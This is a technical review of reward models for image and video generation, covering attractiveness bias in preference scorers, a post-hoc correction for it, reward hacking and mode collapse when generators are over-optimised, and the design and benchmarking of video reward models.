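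Even asking about fidelity may not remove the bias completely. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed 145 participants 109 photographs of real people and told them that about half were AI-generated. Men were more likely to believe a face was real if they found it attractive, and women if they found it either very attractive or very unattractive. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation, and the analysis was limited to faces of the gender each participant was attracted to.

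### A simulated leaderboard

Many image leaderboards turn votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A generator rated D points above another is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model with ratings on a different scale.

Mannering and colleagues used the choices from their user study to simulate a leaderboard that ranked the photographs against the generated faces. When they selected comparisons in which the generated faces were more attractive, the generated faces scored about 124 points higher, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The photographs scored higher when the selected comparisons were ones in which they were more attractive.

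A gap of 124 points is large. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous image generator, enough for second place. But Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't show that any real leaderboard is wrong by 124 points. They chose the comparisons to bring out the effect, and every image was a face. Suppose that one comparison in five on a real leaderboard shows a prominent face, and that the generator with more attractive faces wins 67% of these and half of the rest. It would then win 53.4% overall, a lead of about 24 points, which could still change the order of closely ranked generators.

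### Do reward models have the same bias?

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited synthetic faces with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen one attribute of a face while changing the rest as little as possible. They edited each of CelebA's 40 attributes separately, including smiling, wearing a hat and being attractive. They then scored the edited faces against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

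Of all 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, but not for ImageReward. CLIP's score correlated more strongly with attributes associated with women, such as earrings and heavy makeup, than with attractiveness. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their stronger response to attractiveness probably comes from preference training. The LAION aesthetic predictor learned from human ratings of images but showed no clear pattern, so training on human taste doesn't always produce this bias. Mannering and colleagues, however, treat the predictor as a control that did not learn from preferences.

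The link between attractiveness and score depended partly on the caption. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a caption that named the edited attribute, and captions written by a language model. The language model's captions usually weakened the link, but they removed it only for ImageReward, where it was already weakest.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its annotators described and rated each image before ranking, and their instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. This explanation is plausible but untested, and ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting network, BLIP. Mannering and colleagues also suggest having annotators rate several qualities separately. The annotators for MHP already did that, yet MPS, the model trained on their ratings, still favours attractive faces, so separate ratings may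 not be enough.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger or the image cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues checked the result on unedited photographs. They used only HPSv3 for this, since the other preference models learned mainly from generated images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of 5,500 faces that volunteers had rated for beauty from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores on these photographs.

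They also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 attributes and drops the less useful ones as a penalty grows. Attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next two attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. With standardised attributes, the last one to drop out is always the one with the highest individual correlation, so the fact that attractiveness lasted longest adds little to the correlations. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that once attractiveness is in the model, none of the other 39 attributes adds nearly as much.

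Some of HPSv3's bias may come from the vision-language model (VLM) it started from, rather than from preference data. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open VLMs, including a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that appears to be that starting model. The VLMs saw photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter, and answered questions such as whether the person was confident or insecure. On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 86.2% of the 91 scenarios. In 94.8% of the relevant scenarios, the models showed a halo effect, crediting attractive people with unrelated good qualities. Scoring the same photographs with both HPSv3 and its starting model would show how much bias preference training added. This would also be a cleaner test than the edited faces, because the person, clothes and background stay the same,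 although a filter that smooths skin may also change the apparent quality of the photograph.

### Asking for an unattractive face

The next experiments tested whether these scores change what generators produce. To measure attractiveness, Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, an image network, on the labels from CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. For the main results, the network rated each face from 0 (least attractive) to 1 (most attractive).

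They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore with DRaFT. In both cases, predicted attractiveness trended upwards over three rounds of training. The faces also varied less in attractiveness, partly because many were approaching the top of the scale.

The clearest result comes from optimising noise with ReNO, using HPSv2.1 as the reward and "a photo of an unattractive face" as the prompt. Over 20 steps, the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while their HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The faces had matched the prompt at first, so raising the reward made them less faithful to it. SD-Turbo's faces also became more attractive. SDXL-Turbo's went from 0.49 to 0.69, but they had not been especially unattractive to begin with.

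In a longer run of 50 steps, PixArt-α's faces became more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. A classifier labelled 61 of the run's 300 faces as changing from male to female and three as changing from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. HPSv2.1 had also pushed Cai and colleagues' video generator towards depicting women.

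Part of the rise in predicted attractiveness could come from better drawing. The fine-tuned generators also produced fewer visible flaws, and a predictor trained on photographs may give a lower score to a face with a badly drawn eye. Human ratings of the faces before and after optimisation would help to separate better drawing from greater attractiveness. However, better drawing can't easily explain why so many men became women.

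Newer generators may also beautify women for reasons unrelated to reward models. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces of men and women without asking for any particular look, then compared their CLIP embeddings with those of faces generated as "attractive" or "unattractive". With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the faces were generally closer to the unattractive ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, women's faces were closer to the attractive ones and men's to the unattractive ones. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large among generators that had no preference training. If the same is true of the medium version, something other than preference training must have caused the change, such as the choice of training images.

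### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness and Ŝ is the corrected score. If β₀ is −2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.4 loses 0.8, so the first face's advantage shrinks by one point. The constant β₁ shifts every score equally and can't change a ranking.

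To find the two numbers, they minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, the average of ln[p(A, Ŝ) / (p(A)p(Ŝ))], which is zero when the two are independent. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

They generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, from prompts that describe a face without mentioning attractiveness. For each generator and reward model, they fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on the other 9,000. The table shows the correlation between attractiveness and score before and after the correction.

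| Reward model | FLUX.2 Klein | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

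The correction removed about three quarters of the correlation on average. The rest remained largely because of the λ that Mannering and colleagues chose. They set it to eight times the variance of the scores, which should remove about four fifths of a weak correlation if attractiveness and score both follow bell curves. A larger λ would remove more of the correlation but change the scores more.

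A lower correlation doesn't prove that the corrected score is better. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made a similar correction to text reward models that favour long answers, explicitly assuming that true quality doesn't depend on length. The equivalent assumption for generated faces, that quality doesn't depend on attractiveness, is doubtful. A distorted face is usually both less attractive and worse, so subtracting attractiveness also removes some of the reward for drawing faces properly. Mannering and colleagues could use their own user study to check whether the corrected scores match people's fidelity rankings better than the original scores do.

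The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which reflects the taste of whoever labelled its training data. The beauty ratings in Liang, Lin and colleagues' *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018) came from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, and all the faces are Asian or Caucasian. CelebA's creators say only that a professional company supplied the labels. When two of Wu and colleagues' annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA faces, they disagreed about whether 377 of them were attractive. The predictor matched CelebA's labels 81% of the time, so it may have learned the labellers' taste more than any general standard. If the predictor underrates a group's attractiveness, the correction will raise that group's scores relative to everyone else's.

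Nobody has trained a generator on the corrected face scores. Huang and colleagues ran that test for text, and language models trained with the corrected reward did better on a comparison that adjusts for length. With faces, the correction might need refitting as training changes the generator, since the original correlation for HPSv3 ranges from 0.09 to 0.35 across the five generators. A generator could also raise its reward by producing faces that the predictor wrongly rates as less attractive. The prompts used for fitting didn't mention attractiveness, so it isn't known whether the correction would let a user who asks for an unattractive face get one.

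## What goes wrong when a generator is trained hard on a learned reward?

Training a generator on a learned reward nearly always raises the reward, and at first the images often improve too. In *Z-Reward* (2026), for example, the reward rose and people in a blind comparison preferred the trained generator's images. But if training goes on too long, or the reward is a poor one, the images can get worse while the reward keeps rising.

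Over-optimisation, reward hacking and mode collapse often occur together, but researchers detect them in different ways. To detect over-optimisation, they look for the point during training where the learned reward diverges from a separate measure of quality that the training did not use. Ideally people would judge the quality, but many studies use a VLM or another reward model, which may share some of the faults of the reward model used in training.

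For reward hacking, He and colleagues use a formal definition. Write J(π, R) for the average true quality R of the images from a generator π, and R̃ for the learned reward. The learned reward is hackable if

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

for some generator π that maximises J(π, R̃). In other words, a generator with the highest possible learned reward makes worse images than the untrained reference model. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so in practice researchers look through high-scoring images for features that users did not want. This is a looser test, because a generator may pick up a bad habit and still be better overall than it was before.

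Researchers measure mode collapse by generating several images from one prompt, using a network to estimate how different each pair looks, and averaging the estimates. They can also ask for many different styles and count how many appear.

Researchers have reported these problems since the training methods were introduced. According to *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), the DDPO and DRaFT papers of 2023 had already shown that over-optimised generators lose variety and can produce unrecognisable content. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) adds that DRaFT's developers saw visual patterns specific to each reward. It also cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, who suspected that DRaFT and ReFL, the method published with ImageReward, were especially vulnerable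 because they use the reward's gradient. Later reports describe extreme saturation and visual noise, and *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of training on PickScore or HPS.

### Why rare images matter so much

A reward model's scores for unusual images are extrapolations and may be badly wrong. These errors matter even if the generator seldom makes such images, as the formula for the ideal trained distribution, p*, shows.

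Suppose one in a million of the reference model's images has an odd texture, and the reward model, which was not trained on this texture, scores those images 3 points too high. A test set of a few thousand pairs will almost certainly contain no such image, and best-of-n selection will hardly ever select one. But training with β = 0.2 makes these images e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely relative to the others, so they make up 77% of the output. With β = 1, the factor is only about 20 and they stay rare.

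These invented figures are extreme, and a method that learns only from the generator's own outputs can't reinforce the odd image until the generator produces it. Still, every update favours the images with the highest scores, including those the reward model overrates.

### Training FLUX.2 on preference alone

Ban and colleagues provide the best recent example, because they started from strong generators and had a reward model trained on millions of votes. They trained the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, using only their own Arena reward model as the reward in one run and only PickScore in another. Each of the 150 rounds used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, drawn from a set of 10,000 that Arena's visitors had written. To make the Arena reward model less sensitive to surface features, they had slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of its training images.

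After every 30 rounds they generated images for 1,000 other prompts, and a VLM, Gemini-3.5-flash, compared them with the untrained generator's images. The reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. With PickScore, the trained generator lost more than half of the comparisons at the first check. The table shows how often the best of the five checkpoints beat the untrained generator, as judged by Gemini and, as a second check, by GPT-5.4.

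| Generator | Reward | Wins according to Gemini-3.5-flash | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

These figures slightly overstate the results because Ban and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the same prompts. The judges rank the two rewards differently for FLUX.2-dev, but neither found a clear gain from either. For Ideogram-4, both judges found a clear loss, even though those runs also included a reward for rendering text correctly, because training had damaged that ability. The Ideogram-4 runs therefore did not use preference rewards alone.

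No people judged the preference-only generators, and each result comes from a single run. There is some reason to trust the VLMs' judgments, though, because both preferred a version of FLUX.2-dev trained on a combined reward, and Arena's visitors later rated that version well above the original in blind comparisons.

The images got worse mainly because they stopped following the prompt. On that criterion, both versions of FLUX.2-dev lost more than half of the comparisons and continued to decline, while the version trained on the Arena reward remained competitive on looks. Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single score, which lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object. If beauty is easier to improve, training will keep improving it at the expense of following the prompt. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image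 Models*, saw a similar problem when they combined several aims in one question for a VLM. The aim that was easiest to judge tended to dominate, and training largely neglected the others.

Ban and colleagues also examined 205 failures, but these came from a generator trained on preference together with two checklist rewards, one for including what the prompt asked for and one for leaving out what it didn't. Two faults recurred. Some images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, such as nonsense lettering on a napkin. Others looked photographic when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration in the manner of the Swedish artist Elsa Beskow. The checklist rewards evidently did not prevent these faults, but the audit doesn't show how common they were in the preference-only runs. The published examples from those runs have generic decoration and sometimes lack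 requested content.

### Different rewards, different faults

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece as a language model builds text, on several rewards separately and sorted the faults by reward. With HPS as the reward, the images had vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and they matched their prompts less well. The run's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a VLM trained to check images against the prompt, the scenes became simpler, less varied and less realistic, with the requested object in the middle.

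Liang and colleagues found a similar division in diffusion models. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and templates, while rewards based on checks such as GenEval often did more damage, leaving the requested objects against a bare background. FLUX.2-dev also lost fine detail when Ban and colleagues trained it with a checklist that covered only what the prompt asked for, and it won 37% of comparisons with the original model.

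With every reward they tried, Hong and colleagues found distorted structures in the images, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs or a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly flawed one, and compared the scores.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
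| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| VLM prompt checker | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The table shows two different problems, although Hong and colleagues conclude that the rewards share a blind spot. HPS's choices between the clean and flawed images were close to chance, and the LAION predictor tended to score the flawed image higher. The detector and the prompt checker, by contrast, usually gave both images the same score, and when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four. Training on the detector therefore does little to either encourage or prevent a flaw such as a bent racket.

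A flawed reward can still help a weak generator. On WISE, a benchmark that Hong and colleagues scored with GPT-4o, training on HPS raised the overall score of the small Janus-Pro from 0.278 to 0.359. The same training lowered the larger version's overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475. This difference may help explain why Ideogram-4, which began with a higher Arena rating than FLUX.2-dev, lost more from training on preference.

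The clearest figures on mode collapse come from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts for particular kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts and lighting. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, which raised the model's HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367. Its coverage of the requested styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517. It generated nearly identical faces for different prompts and did not follow requests for black-and-white pictures.

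The collapse would not have shown up in the scores of other preference models. The generator's average PickScore hardly changed, from 0.240 to 0.239, and its ImageReward score rose slightly. Both models score one image at a time, so a set of good images scores well even if they all look alike.

### What a KL penalty changes

Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a KL penalty and concluded that the penalty mostly delays hacking. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, but once a penalised run reached the same reward as an unpenalised one, its images looked similarly hacked. They describe the similarity as qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

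In theory, stopping early can have the same effect as using a penalty, at least in an idealised case. Suppose each round of training without a penalty multiplies every image's probability by e^r and then rescales. After ten rounds the factor is e^(10r), the same as the penalised objective produces with β = 0.1. A larger β is equivalent to stopping sooner. Both methods limit how far the generator moves, but the reward still determines the direction. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping halts training before the collapse without dealing with the cause.

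In practice, training also changes things that the reward doesn't measure, because the updates are noisy. A penalty can limit those changes, which may be why Flow-GRPO found better images at the same reward with the penalty. McAllister and colleagues found that the penalty preserved variety but lowered scores for preference and fit to the prompt, as would be expected if it mainly keeps the generator closer to where it started.

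### Is the reward wrong, or the optimiser?

Most explanations attribute reward hacking to the reward itself, but *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how training uses the reward. The paper identifies the root problem as giving every denoising step the same final reward, partly because the early steps work on little more than noise and their effect on the score is hard to predict. However, *Do Less, Achieve More*, by Yan and largely the same colleagues, had argued that hacking arises essentially because the reward fails to capture people's preferences, and that copying the reward to every step makes hacking worse.

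To support the newer claim, Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its LAION aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6. Comparing methods at equal reward is the right approach. FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, was 95.2 for DDPO and 49.4 for their own method, which uses different rewards for early, middle and late denoising steps. The table gives no FID for the original generator, which suggests that they used its images as the reference set. That would favour their method, because its reward for the late steps penalises any departure from the original generator's image. They concede that some over-optimisation remains when the aesthetic score goes above 7.

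In a cleaner test, McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two optimisers on the same reward, a mix of PickScore and a VLM's score for how well the image fits the prompt, with no KL penalty. One optimiser, Flow-GRPO, reinforces the random noise it adds at each step, most of which has nothing to do with the reward. The other, their own method, makes two slightly different images from the same starting noise and pushes every step towards the higher-scoring one.

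After about 500 rounds, Flow-GRPO began to produce grid patterns and sudden changes of style. Strong stripes appeared on almost every image at round 830 and were gone by round 835. At rounds 670 and 1,000, most images looked like simple cartoons. The new method never produced the grid patterns in equally long training. But after about 200 rounds its images became steadily more saturated, and for a given gain in reward it lost about as much variety as Flow-GRPO.

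The grid patterns that McAllister and colleagues call reward hacking are better explained by random drift, because a pattern that disappears within five rounds is unlikely to be something the reward favours. Drift could also explain the distorted objects that appeared when Hong and colleagues trained on a detector whose score was mostly unaffected by the distortion. The steady rise in saturation looks more like a fault in the reward, although PickScore can't be the part responsible, because it began to fall once the colours became extreme.

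These results also count against the idea that treating all denoising steps alike is the root cause. The method with fewer artefacts pushes all the steps in the same direction. When McAllister and colleagues instead used the reward's gradient to calculate a separate update for each step, the best score on an independent test of fit to the prompt fell from 84.3 to 68.8. Janus-Pro, which has no denoising steps, also developed over-saturated colours when trained on HPS.

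The optimiser may have more influence on variety than McAllister and colleagues found. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with HPSv2.1, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same reward (0.361 and 0.367) and GenEval score (0.522 and 0.517), but DanceGRPO's style coverage was nearly three times as high (0.130 and 0.044). The two methods are closely related, so their settings may account for the difference. Both lost about the same amount of fit to the prompt, so that loss seems to come from the reward.

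A better optimiser therefore removes some faults but brings out others sooner. In experiments by McAllister and colleagues, image quality peaked at about round 200 with the new method, while with Flow-GRPO it kept improving slowly until about round 500. A developer who switches to a more efficient optimiser but keeps the old training schedule may train well past the best checkpoint without noticing, because the reward keeps rising.

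## What is different about judging video?

A video can look good in every frame and still be bad. A runner may move in jerks, or a person's apparent ethnicity may change between frames, as it does in many of the videos in Cai and colleagues' bias study. In an example from *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an apple that should drop from its branch accelerates upwards. A video reward model therefore has to judge motion, consistency between frames and physical plausibility, as well as everything that matters in a still image.

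Visual appeal can outweigh these qualities even in the preference data. Wu, Cui and colleagues built a set of about 6,000 preference pairs by having 15 trained annotators rate videos from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Whether events unfold as they should counts for 40% of the total score, while temporal consistency and visual appeal count for 30% each. A beautiful, steady video of the rising apple might score 1, 5 and 5 (3.4 in total) and beat a plainer, shakier video of a falling apple that scored 5, 2 and 2 (3.2 in total).

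Video also takes far more computation to judge. A five-second clip at 16 frames per second has about 81 frames. VideoReward (also called VideoAlign), the reward model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, samples two frames per second and shrinks each to about 448 × 448 pixels. It receives only ten frames and less than 3% of the pixels from a 1280 × 720 clip of that length, so it can miss a fault that lasts a fraction of a second. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried to give it 48 frames for their benchmark, *IsoVRBench*, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU.

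*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this sampling by scoring the generator's latents, as DiT-Reward does for images. Its reward model covers at least 81 frames at 1280 × 720. Training a generator with it used 13% less memory and took 29% less time than training with VideoReward, which scored at most one small frame in that comparison.

### Ratings, comparisons and ties

Early video reward models learned from ratings. *VideoScore* (2024) introduced a dataset of human ratings on several aspects of 37,600 videos from 11 generators. Scores from the model trained on this dataset had a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings of held-out videos. On pairs of short clips from early generators, the model picked the preferred video 71.7% of the time, leaving out ties. But on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of 26,500 pairs from newer generators, its accuracy was 50.2%, no better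 than guessing. VideoReward scored 72.9% and 73.6% on the same two tests.

VideoReward's training data came from 108,000 videos, which 12 generators made from 16,000 prompts. For each of 182,000 pairs, professional annotators chose the better video or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5, so the team could compare the two kinds of label. Reward models trained on comparisons were more accurate than those trained on ratings at every dataset size, probably because people can often see a difference between two videos that both deserve a 4.

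VideoReward reads a video's visual and motion scores at two markers placed between the video and the prompt. The prompt comes after the markers, so it can't affect these scores. The drawback is that the motion score can't reflect whether the user asked for a running cat or a sleeping one. Reading all three scores from the end of the input would be simpler, but a video's visual score could then change with the prompt.

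The loss extends the Bradley–Terry model to ties. With d for the difference r(A) − r(B),

P(A preferred) = σ(d − ln θ) and P(B preferred) = σ(−d − ln θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant θ sets how common ties are, and the team chose 5. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a tie 67% of the time. If A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people prefer A 60% of the time and call a tie 38% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same videos gave many tied pairs quite different scores, while this version kept most of them close together.

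### Pass or fail

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, object to both comparisons and ratings. Annotators have to guess when two videos for the same prompt are about equally good, and the boundary between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale is unclear. Their annotators instead labelled 250,000 training videos one at a time, marking each pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and fit to the prompt. Any video that passed can then form a preference pair with any video that failed, even if the prompts differ.

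Five annotators tried both tasks on a sample of the data. They agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% on comparisons. Part of this gap arises because people who answer at random agree more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect. Pass-or-fail judgments are therefore more consistent, but they don't show which of two passing videos is better.

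Pairing videos across prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. On held-back videos labelled for plausibility and deformity, the reward model scored 76.7% with cross-prompt pairs and 76.8% with same-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt pairing makes it possible to use prompts that have only one video. Both versions used the pass or fail labels, so this experiment doesn't show that such labels train a better reward model than direct comparisons would. Cross-prompt pairs also allow a new shortcut, because if videos of gymnastics fail more often than videos of people sitting down, a network can lower its loss by giving gymnastics lower scores.

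Lian and colleagues think that the ordinary loss encourages reward hacking because it puts no limit on score differences among good videos. A few that share some irrelevant feature can get very high scores, and a generator will learn to produce that feature. They therefore add pairs in which both videos passed, with the loss

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d).

Kirstain and colleagues used the same loss for ties between images. The loss rises from 0.69 for equal scores to 1.13 for scores 2 points apart. SoliReward leaves out pairs in which both videos fail, since one failure can be much worse than the other.

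The results are good, but they aren't really evidence about hacking. Lian and colleagues trained the generator HunyuanVideo on several reward models and used the automatic benchmark VBench-2.0 to measure how well it depicted people. The score was 0.843 before training, 0.869 after training with the ordinary loss and 0.900 with the added pairs. Training on VideoReward's motion score gave 0.870. The generator from that run ended with a lower motion score (0.16) than the one trained on SoliReward (0.33), which suggests that it learned less rather than that it hacked its reward. Hacking should have raised its motion score a lot while making its videos worse. Lian and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators' videos.

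### When annotators disagree

In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept ratings and tried to repair them. They used Video-Bench, a collection of 8,799 generated videos that four annotators each rated on nine qualities. They treated a video's ratings for a quality as reliable if all four agreed or if one differed from the rest by a single point. By this rule, 28.8% of the videos had unreliable ratings for action and 42.9% for motion effects. They trained a scorer on the reliable ratings and replaced the unreliable ratings with its predictions.

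The final reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. Its loss includes the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the label, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The label puts all its probability on one corrected score, so the distance is smallest when the model does the same rather than representing disagreement among raters. For example, if four people rate a video 2, 2, 5 and 5 and the scorer predicts 3.4, the reward model is trained to put all its probability on 3.4, even though nobody rated the video 3 or 4. Like the filter on HPDv3, this method removes differences in taste along with mistakes.

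The measured benefit is also small. With ties excluded, correcting the labels raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion effects. The test set had only 100 pairs, and these percentages correspond to 66 pairs without ties, so the improvements amount to two pairs for action and one for motion effects.

### IsoVRBench: pairs that need no labels

Like pairs of images, ordinary pairs of videos differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can use shortcuts to choose between them. Li, He and colleagues avoid this by taking a generated video and making a worse version that differs, as far as possible, in only one respect. The original is always the right answer, so no one has to label the pairs. They made 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of change and had human raters check a sample of 45 pairs of each kind.

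The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the original scored higher, for the median and the best of nine reward models. The nine include PickScore, which scores frames separately, as well as VideoReward, VisionReward and three versions of VideoScore.

| How the worse version was made | Quality tested | Median | Best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the video into six segments and shuffle them | Motion | 47.7 | 60.8 | 100 |
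| Keep 8 to 12 frames and hold each until the next | Motion | 39.8 | 71.6 | 93 |
| Regenerate the motion between 8 or 12 original frames | Motion | 56.8 | 84.7 | 100 |
| Change one attribute in the prompt and generate again | Fit to the prompt | 66.2 | 78.9 | 98 |
| Generate again with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 76.8 | 80.5 | 84 |
| Have a weaker generator continue from the first frame | Overall | 69.2 | 76.3 | 98 |
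| Use the weaker generator from the start | Overall | 82.4 | 89.6 | 98 |
| Use an even smaller generator | Overall | 72.9 | 81.6 | 100 |

The reward models did worst on the first two tests, which reuse the original frames and change only their order or timing. The medians look worse than guessing because Li, He and colleagues count a tie as an error, and some models often give both videos in a pair the same score. LiFT did so on 61% of pairs. Excluding ties, the medians are 53.1% for shuffled segments and 54.2% for held frames. The typical reward model is close to guessing on both tests, while people find the answer obvious.

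Sampling more frames didn't solve the problem. VideoReward improved to 66.1% on shuffled segments and 82.3% on held frames at its best settings, but the average gain across all models was only 1.5 points for shuffling and 4.4 for holding. Two general-purpose VLMs, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, got worse at detecting shuffled segments with more frames. Both are now old, and newer VLMs may do better.

Existing benchmarks would not have exposed this weakness. Across the nine models, accuracy on five published benchmarks had no significant correlation with accuracy on shuffled segments, though VideoGen-RewardBench was better at predicting accuracy on held frames, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Li, He and colleagues also built a predictor that picks whichever generator usually beats the other, without using the videos. It was right on 77.4% of the pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with 73.2%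 for VideoReward. A reward model can therefore do well on this benchmark by recognising each generator's look, which is useless in reinforcement learning, where all the videos come from the same generator.

### Training on these pairs

Li, He and colleagues used the same eight changes to make 160,000 training pairs from other prompts. They trained one reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone and made another, IsoVRM-VR, by training VideoReward further on them. On the shuffled segments in IsoVRBench, IsoVRM-Q2 scored 84.9% and IsoVRM-VR scored 89.5%. This shows that a small VLM can learn to judge frame order, but not that it would detect a kind of damage missing from its training.

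They then trained the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B separately on IsoVRM-Q2, IsoVRM-VR and VideoReward. Human raters compared each pair of the resulting generators on 80 prompts in three rounds, giving 240 judgements per pair. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator beat the VideoReward generator 56.2% of the time, and the IsoVRM-VR generator beat the VideoReward generator 57.1% of the time. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator also beat the IsoVRM-VR generator 54.6% of the time, so adding human preference data did not clearly help.

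These margins are small. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 56.2% about 6% of the time if the judgements were independent, but they aren't, because each round used the same 80 prompts. Judgements from different rounds also agreed only 63% of the time on that comparison. The safest reading is that automatically made pairs did at least as well here as VideoReward's 182,000 human-labelled ones, which is still impressive because they need no annotators. The raters did not compare any of the three with the untrained generator, so we don't know whether people would see any improvement from training.

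Training reward models to judge frame order also didn't make generators better at putting motions in order. On VBench-2.0's test of whether motions happen in the requested order, the untrained generator scored 19.9% and the three trained ones scored between 13.8% and 17.7%. The trained generators also scored lower on mechanics and on whether motion makes sense. One explanation is that a generator rarely produces shuffled videos, so a reward for avoiding them gives it little to learn from. Most of the overall gain from the two new reward models came from better consistency between viewpoints, which rose from 31% to 70%.

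### Higher reward from less movement

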